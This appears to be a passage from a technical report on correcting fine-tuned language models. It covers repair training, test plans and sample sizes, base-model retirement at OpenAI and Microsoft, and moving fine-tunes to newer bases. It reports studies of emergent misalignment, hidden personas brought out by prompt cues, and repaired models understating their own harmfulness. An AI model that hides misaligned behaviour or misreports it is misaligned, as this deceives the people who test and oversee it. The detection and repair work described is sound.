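Supervised repair could also make a model worse at general tasks. In one case, a LoRA repair cut Llama's average score on such tasks from 77.5 to 55.8. Zhang, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the model becoming worse at following instructions, including those about the format of its answers. A customer whose software has to read those answers might find the repaired model useless even if it had lost no knowledge.

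Gemma, by contrast, was very safe to begin with, giving unsafe answers to only 2% of the questions, and most attempts to damage it failed. Repairing the barely damaged models with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made them less safe. One likely reason is that the good reply in a preference pair only has to be better than the bad one. If Gemma's own reply would have been safer than both, training it to imitate the better of the two could make it less safe.

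A host should test each fine-tuned model before deciding whether to repair it, because repairing every customer's model could damage the ones that didn't need it.

The 950 pairs, which covered 19 kinds of harm, worked much better than a set of 500 pairs covering 10. With the smaller set, one repair of Llama reduced unsafe answers only from 74% to 63%.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also damaged and repaired the same Llama model five times in a row. Its general ability declined modestly, and each repair left it a little less safe than the one before. The decline might be smaller for a host that revises its standard every year, because it wouldn't deliberately damage the model between repairs. Even so, it would be sensible for the host to keep the customer's original fine-tune and start each new repair from that copy instead of from the last repaired version.

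Like the tests of patches, these experiments restored old behaviour and did not test a new standard. More training should be able to teach new refusals too, since the developer teaches them to its own models that way, but a host would have to check that the customer's model followed the new rule in the customer's type of conversation.

### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

A host may be able to avoid repairing some fine-tunes by going back to a checkpoint, an intermediate version saved during the customer's training. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had mostly learned its task. In five of the seven open-model training runs where it appeared, an earlier checkpoint had at least 90% of the task skill and no detectable misalignment. The task was writing insecure code, so the trade-off might differ for a customer with a legitimate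 task.

Schreiber and Goldstein had no suitable checkpoints for GPT-4o, because OpenAI saves them only at the end of the last few passes over the data and these experiments lasted a single pass. They instead trained it again at a much lower learning rate, which means smaller changes at each step. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance, but a host could do the same only if it still had the customer's data.

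An earlier checkpoint can also have hidden problems. On prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, an early checkpoint of the large model Qwen3-235B did about as badly as the fully trained model.

### A test plan for repaired fine-tunes

The host should choose its questions and pass marks before the repair, so that it can't pick the questions the repaired model happens to answer well. It can then run five checks:

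1. **The same questions before and after.** Ask the base model, the old fine-tune and the repaired fine-tune an identical set. Schreiber and Goldstein offer a model for this, with 240 prompts covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and seeking power.
2. **Questions in the customer's format.** Ask them again with the customer's system prompt, templates and usual vocabulary. If the fine-tune works as an agent, give it tasks with the tools it normally uses.
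3. **Harmless requests that sound dangerous.** Count how many of these the model refuses, using examples from the customer's own field.
4. **The customer's task.** Score the model on examples that neither the customer nor the host used for training, and check the format of the answers as well as their content.
5. **Several random seeds.** Run the repair at least three times and test every result.

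The first check compares the model before and after fine-tuning, because a fine-tuned model may have inherited a fault from its base. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) proposes a benchmark that makes this comparison. The benchmark also pairs each harmful training set with a similar harmless one, to separate the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning in general. A host could also give the base model the same repair training as a control. If the base model became less safe, as Gemma did, the repair training would be at fault.

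For the second check, the host needs to know what the customer's data looks like. If the host still has the training file, an AI agent like the one Egler and colleagues built could read the file and write the test prompts. Otherwise, it would have to ask the customer for typical prompts.

Some cues are easy to guess from the training data, but others are very hard. When Dubiński and colleagues trained models partly on bad security advice, adding "Explain as if I'm a complete beginner" to a question brought out misaligned answers. A harder cue to guess came from another experiment, in which they used a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when role-playing while training GPT-4.1 on data that gave it a hidden Hitler persona. A prompt telling the trained model never to adopt unexpected characters could also bring the persona out. The host should therefore try variations on the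 customer's prompts, including some with the opposite meaning, and accept that it will miss some cues.

Two training runs on the same data can end differently if they use different random seeds. Three of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested became misaligned with one seed but not the other. If only one of three repair runs passes, the host should test that model again with new questions or change the repair, rather than simply release the model, because it may have passed by luck.

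Asking the model whether it is safe is a poor substitute for these checks. Vaugrante and colleagues found that models' descriptions of themselves tracked their actual behaviour fairly well overall. But after repair, the trivia models rated themselves at 0.14 on average for harmfulness and related faults, while their measured harmfulness was 0.43.

Looking inside the model may be more useful, which a host can do because it has the weights. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that they call the toxic persona, which also appears when the model reads speech by morally dubious characters. The pattern became noticeably more active when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still passed the ordinary misalignment test. A host could measure the pattern before and after a repair, using prompts in the customer's format. If activity stayed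 high, the host would have a reason to keep investigating even if all the answers seemed fine.

### How many answers to collect

Rare failures need large samples. If each answer has a probability p of being misaligned, and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the host needs this to be no more than 0.05:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

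With p = 0.0041, the rate that Dubiński and colleagues found under the coding instruction, n is about 730. The required sample grows quickly as failures become rarer:

| True failure rate | Answers for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Answers for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.41% | 730 | 1,121 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.04% | 7,488 | 11,511 |

The bottom row is roughly the failure rate for the repaired GPT-4o on plain questions. A host that collected 730 answers to those questions would have about a 75% chance of seeing no failures. With the coding instruction, the same number of answers would almost certainly include at least one failure. Testing with that instruction therefore lets the host avoid a tenfold increase in sample size.

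If all 730 answers are good, the host can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that type of prompt is at most about 0.41%. At that rate, 10,000 similar requests a day could still produce about 41 bad answers.

Real answers aren't independent, because failures cluster on certain questions. In the repaired GPT-4o, failures were concentrated on two of the eight questions. If all the failures fell on those two, the failure rate there was about 1.6%.

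Suppose a quarter of the questions a host might ask are vulnerable in this way. If the host asks 730 different questions once each, it still has a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If it instead asks eight questions about 91 times each, the chance falls to about 82%, mainly because the model may handle all eight well. If only one question in 20 is vulnerable, and those questions fail correspondingly more often, a host that asks only eight questions would miss the problem about two times in three. The host should therefore ask many different questions a few times each, then repeat any that produce a bad answer a hundred times or more.

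The automated grader also makes mistakes. At a failure rate of 0.41%, 730 answers contain three bad ones on average. A grader that wrongly flagged 1% of the good answers would add about seven false alarms. One person could read those ten answers in a few minutes. But across 10,000 fine-tunes there would be about 73,000 false alarms, so a large host would need a second, more accurate model to check the flagged answers before people read the ones that are still flagged.

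## When the base model is retired

A host that never corrects a fine-tuned model will still stop running it eventually, when it retires the base model. Under its current rule, OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model on the same date as its base, which ends the old behaviour regardless of how the customer's training changed the model. But OpenAI's stated reasons for its shutdown dates are mostly commercial and practical, and the shutdown can come years after a developer has changed its safety standard.

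### The difference between deprecated and shut down

OpenAI lists each of its models as active, deprecated or shut down. When it deprecates a model, it announces a shutdown date, and the model remains available until then. After that, customers' software can no longer reach the model through the standard API.

OpenAI doesn't always keep to these definitions. In May 2026, it told customers that it would disable fine-tuned models "only when the underlying base model is deprecated". By its own definition, it deprecated GPT-4o on 14 October 2026, when it announced the model's retirement, but customers can use their fine-tunes of GPT-4o until the shutdown on 14 January 2027. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one reply says that OpenAI must have meant "shut off". Another repeats OpenAI's wording and adds that customers usually get three months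 or longer.

GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT caused more confusion. OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that the removal would take place on 13 February, with no changes to the API "at this time". A customer then asked, in *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, what this meant for GPT-4o fine-tunes, since OpenAI offered no fine-tuning of GPT-5. The fine-tunes turned out to have another eleven months left.

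An older promise on OpenAI's retirement page is even more misleading. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) points out that the page still said fine-tunes "are not affected" when the base model is retired. The August 2026 version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* shows that this sentence belongs to notices from 2023 and 2024 and covers only the models in those notices.

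OpenAI shut down the June 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo in September 2024 but let its fine-tunes keep running. It later set 23 October 2026 as the end date for all fine-tunes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so some could run for 25 months after their base model was shut down. A host that keeps the weights can run a fine-tune for as long as it likes, so shutting down a fine-tune with its base model is a policy that OpenAI adopted and could change.

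### Notice periods and the safety exception

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model. The minimum is three months for specialised variants and image generators, and customers using preview models may get as little as two weeks.

All of these minimums have an exception for safety or compliance concerns, which would let OpenAI quickly shut down a base model and all its fine-tunes if it found a serious danger in them. In August, OpenAI promised to give as much notice as reasonably possible in such cases, but that sentence is missing from the November version.

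On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Codex programming models three days later. It did not give safety as the reason, and its present notice periods may not have existed then. But the case shows that a developer can retire a model within days if it is willing to upset its customers.

### OpenAI's wind-down

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service while also retiring the models that customers fine-tuned there. The two schedules fit together as follows:

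| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Customers who have not used a fine-tune in the past 60 days can no longer train new ones |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tunes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini, babbage-002 and davinci-002 shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | The remaining customers can no longer train new fine-tunes |
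| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tunes |

The May and July changes restrict only training. A customer who had not used a fine-tuned model for months could still use it in August, but could not train a new one.

It appears that no self-serve fine-tune will be available after 14 January. OpenAI doesn't say this outright, but two of its lists imply it. In August, OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed the models open to fine-tuning as GPT-4.1, its mini and nano versions, the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, and o4-mini. OpenAI scheduled nano and o4-mini to shut down in October and the others in January, along with GPT-4o mini, which customers could also fine-tune from 2024. OpenAI may have fine-tuned newer models for selected customers under private agreements, but its public timeline doesn't cover them.

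A customer who trains a fine-tune just before the 6 January deadline will be able to use it for little more than a week.

### Why three months instead of six

OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, exactly three months ahead. The six-month minimum notice should apply to GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because they are neither previews nor specialised variants. Two weeks before that announcement, OpenAI had given users of GPT-5.1 six months' notice.

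Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out the short notice and finds no explanation for it from OpenAI. The safety exception would permit it, but OpenAI has not said it is using the exception. The date falls eight days after the end of new training jobs, so the company may have wanted to close the whole service at once. Customers can't tell whether they have lost three months of notice because of a safety problem or for scheduling convenience.

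The difference matters because if OpenAI had found something dangerous in GPT-4o, customers would want to stop using their fine-tunes immediately rather than on the last permitted day.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's stated reasons for retiring models have varied. In September 2025, it said it was retiring a set of older models with declining usage. For the models that ended in October 2026, it said it wanted "to improve reliability" and make it easier for developers to choose a model. OpenAI mentions safety only in its general remark about launching safer models, not as a reason for these retirements.

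OpenAI gave a different reason for closing its fine-tuning service. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email in which OpenAI told developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones. Writing a good prompt had become cheaper and faster than fine-tuning, so OpenAI was seeing fewer uses that needed fine-tuning.

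This is probably true of many customers. Someone who fine-tuned GPT-4o in 2024 to produce a fixed report layout can very likely get the same result by describing the layout to a current model. It is less convincing for customers who trained a small model because it was quick and cheap, or who needed a consistent style over thousands of conversations. One customer in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* uses a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters, and says that prompts and retrieved documents don't produce a consistent enough personality.

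### One customer's GPT-4.1 nano fine-tune

Planning for the wind-down was hardest for customers who had fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in its family. One of them wrote on OpenAI's forum that they used nano for a classification task because it responded quickly. On 22 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire fine-tunes of nano on 23 October.

OpenAI at first suggested gpt-5-nano as the replacement, but did not offer it for fine-tuning. The customer expected it to get the classifications wrong without fine-tuning. On 11 June, seven weeks after the April notice, OpenAI deprecated gpt-5-nano too, with a shutdown date of 11 December. A customer who moved to gpt-5-nano at the October deadline would have had to move again seven weeks later.

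By August, OpenAI was recommending gpt-5.4-nano to these customers instead. It didn't offer fine-tuning for that model either, and has since announced that it will shut the model down on 1 April 2027. It now recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for both. According to Digital Matters, Luna costs less per token than GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or their mini versions, but it reasons before answering by default, which can make it slower and sometimes more expensive. A customer who chose nano for its speed would need to test Luna carefully, perhaps with its reasoning turned down.

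The customer could instead have fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, which was still open to active customers and, in April, had no retirement date. But on 14 October, nine days before nano's shutdown, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.1 mini too. Retraining and testing would have given the customer twelve more weeks.

Fine-tuning on the same data at Microsoft would have worked much better for the customer, who would have kept the same base model, including its old safety training. Microsoft's June schedule allows fine-tunes of GPT-4.1 nano to run until 14 October 2027, almost a year after OpenAI's end date.

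### The same snapshot at Microsoft

Microsoft retires a fine-tune in two stages. First it stops customers from training new fine-tunes of a base model, and later it stops the existing ones from running. Its schedule from June 2026 gives much later dates than OpenAI's:

| Base model | Fine-tunes end at OpenAI | Fine-tunes end at Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), GPT-4o mini | 14 January 2027 | 1 October 2027 |
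| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 January 2027 | 14 October 2027 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 23 October 2026 | 14 October 2027 |
| o4-mini | 23 October 2026 | 16 October 2027 |

Microsoft's existing customers can also make new fine-tunes of GPT-4o until at least 1 April 2027, and of GPT-4.1 until at least 14 April 2027. Both dates are about three months after OpenAI shuts these models down.

Microsoft has extended these dates more than once. In February 2026, its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026) gave 31 March 2027 as the last day for running GPT-4o fine-tunes. The June schedule added another six months. The post explained the extension on commercial grounds, saying that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens (fragments of text) through fine-tunes of the two models and that Microsoft wanted to give them more time. It also invited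 other developers to bring over their training data from elsewhere.

OpenAI's customers may have learned of its January shutdown too late to start fine-tuning at Microsoft instead. Under Microsoft's June schedule, new customers can't fine-tune a model once the base model retires, which was due on 1 October 2026 for GPT-4o and 14 October for GPT-4.1. OpenAI announced its shutdown on 14 October. Unless Microsoft has changed its dates, a customer who learned of the shutdown from that announcement could no longer start fine-tuning GPT-4o at Microsoft and had at most a few hours to start with GPT-4.1.

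Some base models will also remain available elsewhere after OpenAI shuts them down. In Microsoft's separate cloud for the US government, the ordinary version of GPT-4.1 stays available until 14 October 2027, nine months after OpenAI withdraws it.

Retirement is as final at Microsoft as at OpenAI. Every request to a retired model returns an error code meaning that the model is gone.

OpenAI's January shutdown therefore covers only the fine-tunes on its own servers. If OpenAI had retired GPT-4o because of a dangerous fault, fine-tunes with the same fault could keep running on Microsoft's servers for another eight and a half months, unless Microsoft acted too.

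### Google and Amazon

Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini models on Google Cloud and Anthropic's Claude on Amazon's Bedrock. The Claude option ended by 10 September, when Claude 3 Haiku reached its end of life on Bedrock.

A Claude customer on Bedrock was therefore in much the same position as OpenAI's customers will be in January. The old base model had been retired, and Amazon offered no newer Claude model to fine-tune. Google's customers are better off as long as Google keeps offering newer Gemini models for fine-tuning, because they can retrain before an old one is retired.

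### What happened to fine-tunes of GPT-3

OpenAI has shut down a whole generation of fine-tunes before. Its first fine-tuning service let customers train the GPT-3 models ada, babbage, curie and davinci. In July 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down these models on 4 January 2024, and in August it confirmed that every fine-tune made through the service would stop working the same day.

OpenAI did not move customers' fine-tunes to new base models. Customers had to train new fine-tunes through a new service, using babbage-002, davinci-002 or GPT-3.5 Turbo. This was inconvenient but possible for anyone who still had the training data.

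Moving to a newer base model didn't always improve safety. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 Turbo as an assistant to follow instructions and refuse some requests. But babbage-002 and davinci-002 were plain text-completion models, so customers who chose either one got a newer base without that safety training.

OpenAI has since retired those replacements too. It stopped accepting new training jobs for babbage-002 and davinci-002 in October 2024 and scheduled their fine-tunes to end in October 2026. A customer who replaced a GPT-3 fine-tune with a davinci-002 one would have to replace it again in less than three years.

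The old models will probably stop working in January the way others did in the 2024 shutdown, when fine-tunes that had worked for years all stopped on one date, including those whose owners had done nothing wrong. Customers may respond differently this time, because they can't rebuild at OpenAI as they could in 2024.

### What customers object to

OpenAI's customers complain most about the work they will lose. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, one customer asked the company to spare the fine-tunes that many had spent "disproportionate amounts of time" adapting to their needs. The same customer dismissed reliability and simpler model selection as reasons for removing models that people depend on. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, another customer asked whether the money spent on a GPT-4.1 mini fine-tune was wasted. The reply predicted six months' notice,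 but OpenAI gave three.

The training itself usually costs little. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o fine-tuning in August 2024, it charged $25 per million training tokens, so a customer could train on 2 million tokens for $50. But collecting good examples and checking the results against real work can take weeks of staff time. Customers can reuse the examples on another model, but they have to repeat much of the checking.

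Customers also had some reason to expect more control. OpenAI told them in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that their fine-tuned models "remain entirely under your control". In context, this was mainly a promise about data and privacy, but a customer could easily have read it as a promise that the model would stay available.

Customers have only three months to find every place where they use an old model, choose a replacement and test it, and the last weeks fall over Christmas and New Year. OpenAI shut down its model-testing platform at the end of November, so customers who ran evaluations there had to move them too.

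These are good arguments for longer notice but weaker ones for keeping old fine-tunes indefinitely, because a host with fewer base models has fewer safety patches to prepare and can correct the remaining fine-tunes more easily.

### How well retirement works as a safety correction

Retiring the base model is the most reliable way for a host to correct the fine-tuned models it runs, because those models stop answering. By contrast, a customer's private code may get past a filter, and bad behaviour that appears only on unusual prompts may survive a repair. Retirement also doesn't require the customer's data or permission, and the host doesn't have to test thousands of models to find out whether it worked.

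OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown. It doesn't say whether this includes fine-tunes, but if it does, some could stay in use after their official shutdown. A host can also reverse a retirement if it still has the weights. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying users said they needed more time.

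Retirement is also slow. OpenAI opened GPT-4o to fine-tuning on 20 August 2024, so a fine-tune made that week could run for almost 29 months before the shutdown in January 2027. If OpenAI had decided in January 2025 that the snapshot flattered people too much, and had relied on retirement alone to fix it, the fine-tunes would have kept flattering people for two more years. For a fault discovered at a random point in those 29 months, the average wait would be more than 14 months. Microsoft will shut down its last fine-tunes of this snapshot almost 38 months after the date in the snapshot's name.

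Before a base model is retired, a host can still test and monitor the models fine-tuned from it. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o fine-tuning, it said that it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them, though its customer guide describes only a test at the end of training. If OpenAI continued this testing and monitoring, it may have found some unsafe fine-tuned models long before their base model was retired, but it didn't explain in the announcement what would happen to a running model that failed.

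The safety exception could shorten the wait, but only for a serious fault. If OpenAI shut down GPT-4o within a week, every customer using the ordinary model would also lose it, including hospitals and banks whose products worked safely. A shutdown that sudden might be right if the model helped people make poisons, but it would probably do more harm than slightly excessive flattery.

Retirement also leaves the customer without a corrected model, so whether people end up safer depends on what replaces the fine-tune. A customer who moves to GPT-6 Luna benefits from several generations of newer safety training. One who already fine-tunes at Microsoft can train on the same old snapshot there, and the only safety gain is that the data and the finished model must pass Microsoft's current checks.

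Other customers may stop using closed models. One customer in *Deprecation notice* would rather move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models than fine-tune with OpenAI again. Customers who download an open model and fine-tune it themselves can keep it as long as they like, and no later shutdown will affect it. Some will have left because OpenAI retired a fine-tune it could still have filtered or repaired.

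## Moving a fine-tune to a newer base model

A customer whose base model is shutting down can try to move the fine-tune's skill to a newer base, which also brings the developer's newer safety training. There are four ways to do this:

1. Prompt the new model. The customer describes the task in the instructions, perhaps with some worked examples, and does no fine-tuning.
2. Retrain on the original data. This takes the customer's examples, including the correct answers, and a new base that the host has opened to fine-tuning.
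3. Train on the old fine-tune's answers. The old model answers a set of prompts, and the new base learns to answer the same way. Nobody needs the original answers, but someone has to collect the old model's answers before it shuts down.
4. Carry the weight difference across. The host works out what fine-tuning changed in the old base and adds the same change to the new one. This takes no examples and no training, but only the host can do it, because it needs the weights.

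### Adding the old change to the new base

The formula for carrying a fine-tune across is

moved model = new base + (old fine-tune − old base)

For an adapter, the part in brackets is simply γAB. Rearranging the terms gives the same model:

moved model = old fine-tune + (new base − old base)

In the second form, the host adds to the fine-tune every change the developer made between the two bases, including any new refusals. If this worked, it would go further than the safety patches researchers have tested on unchanged bases, which mostly restored old refusals.

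Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the old base and 0.45 in the new one. An honest customer's training moved it to 0.58, so the formula gives 0.53. A malicious customer's training moved it to 0.20, so the formula gives 0.15. The malicious model receives the developer's update, but its weight is still 0.30 below the new base, as it was below the old one.

The formula gives an answer whenever the two bases have the same shape, but the answer may be a bad model. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, tried it on Llama 3.0 and Llama 3.1, two versions of an open model with 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the instruction-following version of Llama 3.0 on about 15,000 examples in each of three languages, then added each weight difference to the instruction-following version of Llama 3.1. The scores are percentages on a general knowledge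 test in each language:

| Model | Malagasy | Sinhala | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old base | 23.1 | 23.3 | 30.8 |
| Old fine-tune | 30.8 | 29.0 | 43.2 |
| New base | 27.6 | 33.0 | 27.7 |
| New base plus old difference | 32.3 | 32.3 | 43.2 |

A customer with a Turkish model would get the old score back without any training, and one with a Malagasy model would score slightly higher than before. In Sinhala, the new base beat the old fine-tune, so the customer should just use the new base. Lin and colleagues did not retrain Llama 3.1 on the same examples, so the table doesn't show whether retraining would have scored higher.

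Lin and colleagues also transferred instruction training from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1. Meta makes the instruction-following version of each Llama by further training a raw model that has only learned to predict text. The researchers took the change in weights that this training produced in Llama 3.0 and added it to the raw Llama 3.1. Its score for following instructions rose from 36.4 to 83.3, slightly above the 80.5 of Meta's own instruction-following Llama 3.1. But on a set of hard maths problems it scored only 29.9, about the same as the instruction-following Llama 3.0 (28.8) and far below Meta's Llama 3.1 version (50.3).

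In the other direction, the Llama 3.0 base model with the newer instruction training scored 44.7 on the same problems. About three-quarters of the improvement in maths between the two instruction-following models therefore transferred with the newer training. A developer might be able to move newer safety training onto an older model in the same way, but Lin and colleagues did not test refusals. The older model also did worse on difficult science questions with the newer training, scoring 25.9 compared with 31.5 with its own.

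The host also has to subtract the safety-trained base that the customer started from, rather than the raw model, from the fine-tuned model. If it subtracted the raw model, the difference would include all of the old safety training, and adding that to the new base could bring back the old standard.

### How close the two bases need to be

Lin and colleagues tested when carrying a fine-tune across matches ordinary retraining, using five checkpoints from the training of one open model, OLMo 2 7B. Three came from a first stage of training on general web text and two from a second stage on higher-quality and more specialised text. The researchers fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same 220,000 maths examples, then added the resulting change in weights to the other checkpoints.

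The final checkpoint scored 65.5% on school maths without fine-tuning and 75.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. Adding the weight difference from fine-tuning the other second-stage checkpoint instead gave 77.1%, slightly better than fine-tuning the final checkpoint directly. The difference from the end of the first stage gave 70.3%. Differences from earlier in the first stage lowered the score to 19.6% and 17.3%.

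Lin and colleagues conclude that the new base has to be fairly capable already, as well as close to the old one. The last first-stage checkpoint was weak at maths, scoring 24.4%. Adding the best difference from another checkpoint raised its score only to 39.8%, compared with 60.4% after ordinary fine-tuning.

These checkpoints all came from one training run, so they were probably more closely related than most pairs of commercial models. Customers can't tell from a version number how closely two closed models are related. Only the developer knows whether it trained the old model further or started again, so any separate company that hosts the fine-tunes would have to get this information from the developer.

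An adapter can perform worse on a newer base model even when that model is closely related to the original. *PortLLM* (2025) proposes using an old adapter unchanged on an updated base. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this after training Llama 3.1 8B further on biomedical papers, then shop reviews, computer science papers and news. At every stage, the old adapter did worse than it had on the original base but better than no adapter.

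### Bases trained from a different start

Carrying across usually fails when the developer trained the new base from a different random start, even if the two bases have exactly the same shape. The reason is that the order of the units inside a layer is arbitrary. If W₁ and W₂ are the weights of two successive layers, σ is the operation between them and P is a matrix that shuffles the units, then

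(W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

P reorders the first layer's units and Pᵀ reorders the second layer's connections to match, so the output stays the same. Two training runs can therefore learn similar things but store them in different units. Unit 12 in the old base might have the same function as unit 700 in the new one. If fine-tuning strengthened unit 12, adding the same change to the new base would strengthen its unit 12, which does something else.

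Re-basin methods reorder units so that the two base models line up before adding the fine-tune's changes. Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, do this for transformers, the type of network used in nearly all language models. They first pair up the attention heads, the parallel parts of a layer that relate different pieces of the input to each other. They compare heads by the singular values of their weights, a set of numbers that stays the same however a head's units are ordered. They then match the units within each pair of heads, and adjust the shortcuts that carry a layer's input around it so that the routes through and around the layer use the same order.

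The host would need to find the shuffle only once for each pair of bases and could then reuse it for every fine-tune. But the gains so far are small. Rinaldi and colleagues tested mainly small image classifiers, using two bases with the same design but different training data. Without fine-tuning, the new base correctly classified 49.0% of satellite images. Adding the old difference directly lowered this by 7.6 points, while adding the shuffled difference raised it by 5.0. On pictures of house numbers, adding the old difference directly lowered accuracy by 22.0 points, while adding the shuffled one raised it by 3.6.

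The old fine-tunes had scored well above 95% on both tasks, so alignment recovered at most about a tenth of the lost skill. Using ten labelled images per class to set the strength for each layer raised the gains to 10.0 and 10.5 points, but a customer who had paid for 95% accuracy would still consider the move a failure.

Shuffling also can't help when the new base has a different number of layers or a different vocabulary. In *LoRASuite*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) try to map an adapter onto a new base despite such differences and then train it briefly. They reported better maths results than full retraining for some models, but the method did very badly in a later test by another group, described below.

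### Preparing an adapter for later updates

A host could also plan for the move when it first trains the fine-tune. *Adapt Once, Thrive with Updates* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-7B and its successor Qwen2.5-7B, which the paper describes as the older model trained further. The attention layers behaved similarly in both, but the feed-forward layers, which researchers think store much of a model's knowledge, had changed more.

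The Trans-PEFT method therefore discourages the adapter from relying on particular parts of the feed-forward layers. During fine-tuning, it randomly switches off some of their units, and sometimes the output of a whole layer. The adapter has to learn to do the task when some of the stored knowledge is missing, so it may also work when an update to the base model has moved that knowledge.

On eight tests of common-sense reasoning, an ordinary LoRA adapter averaged 84.1% on the old Qwen base and 69.1% when moved directly to the new one. An adapter prepared with Trans-PEFT averaged 84.3% after the move, close to the 85.1% from retraining. The prepared adapter was weaker on yes-or-no questions. It scored 63.3% after the move, below the ordinary adapter's 73.1% on the old base but well above its 18.1% after a direct move.

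A host could use this method without the customer's help, since the host runs the training job. But the method would not help existing fine-tunes, and Gu and colleagues say it does not work when a developer trains a new base model from scratch, as Meta did between Llama 2 and Llama 3. It is most useful for a developer that expects to release several updates of the same base. OpenAI is about to stop accepting the new training jobs that could use it.

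### Rebuilding a fine-tune from its own answers

Training the new model on the old model's answers avoids the need to match weights. *Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to do this on a phone, where a personal adapter has learned one user's habits but the phone no longer has the choices the adapter learned from. A host that has an old fine-tune but not the customer's labelled data is in a similar position.

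Heirloom works in two phases. First, the phone runs the old personal model on a set of stored inputs and records its answers. Then it unloads that model, loads the new base and trains a new adapter to reproduce the answers, so it never has to hold both bases in memory at once. Training starts from a general adapter for the same task, which the researchers assume the phone's maker would supply.

For tasks with a fixed list of answers, Heirloom records a probability for each one. In the main test, the model chose one of 15 tags for a film. Training minimises

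loss = Σ p_old(tag) × log( p_old(tag) / p_new(tag) )

summed over the tags and averaged over the films. If the old model gave "dark comedy" 60% and "violence" 40%, and the new model gives them 90% and 10%, the loss is about 0.31. It falls to zero when the new model gives 60% and 40% too. The new model therefore learns how undecided the old one was as well as which tag it preferred. Copying only the preferred tag gave accuracies 1.8 to 3.3 points lower.

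Chen and colleagues tested three upgrades to a new generation. Two went from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, one between the smaller versions (1.7 billion parameters to 2 billion) and one between the versions with 4 billion. The third replaced Phi-3.5-mini with Phi-4-mini. The Qwen upgrades changed the number of layers, replaced three-quarters of the attention layers with a different kind, and enlarged the vocabulary from about 152,000 to 248,000 entries. An old adapter could not simply load on the new base. The table gives the average accuracy for 19 users, each with between 92 and 251 films:

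| Model | Qwen 2B upgrade | Qwen 4B upgrade | Phi upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old personal model | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New base, no adapter | 19.9% | 34.3% | 26.3% |
| General adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| General adapter, eight labelled examples in the prompt | 39.4% | 49.8% | 50.9% |
| Heirloom, stored inputs | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| Heirloom, public prompts | 53.8% | 58.0% | 55.1% |
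| Retraining on labelled data | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

Heirloom roughly preserved the old personal model's accuracy and was never more than 1.7 points behind retraining. The test included only 19 users, so the true gap could be larger, up to nearly 4 points on the Qwen 4B upgrade. The method depended on the old personal model's answers. When the researchers instead used the old base with only a general adapter as the teacher, accuracy was 10.6 to 15.0 points below the old personal model's.

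The row for public prompts matters most to a host that has kept no customer data. In that test, the old model answered 512 film descriptions taken from other people's data, and the new model came within two points of the old one. When the new base wrote the descriptions itself, the loss was 1.3 to 2.2 points. A host may therefore be able to rebuild a fine-tune without the customer's examples if it knows the task. However, *LoRA-X* (2025) warns that invented data may be impractical to make and not representative enough. That seems likely for a specialised legal or medical model, whose prompts are much harder to imitate than film descriptions.

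Copying weights did much worse. On the Phi upgrade, some of the old adapter's matrices had the right shape for the new base. Copying just those matrices changed 107 of 2,555 predictions and raised accuracy by 0.3 points over the new base with no adapter. Retraining from this partial copy gave an accuracy 4.5 points lower than retraining from the general adapter.

Chen and colleagues also tried LoRASuite's mapping on the Phi upgrade. Accuracy was 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the new base alone, and training on up to 100 labelled examples raised it only to 26.2%. The released code did not support these two models, so they wrote their own version from the published equations. The original software might have done better.

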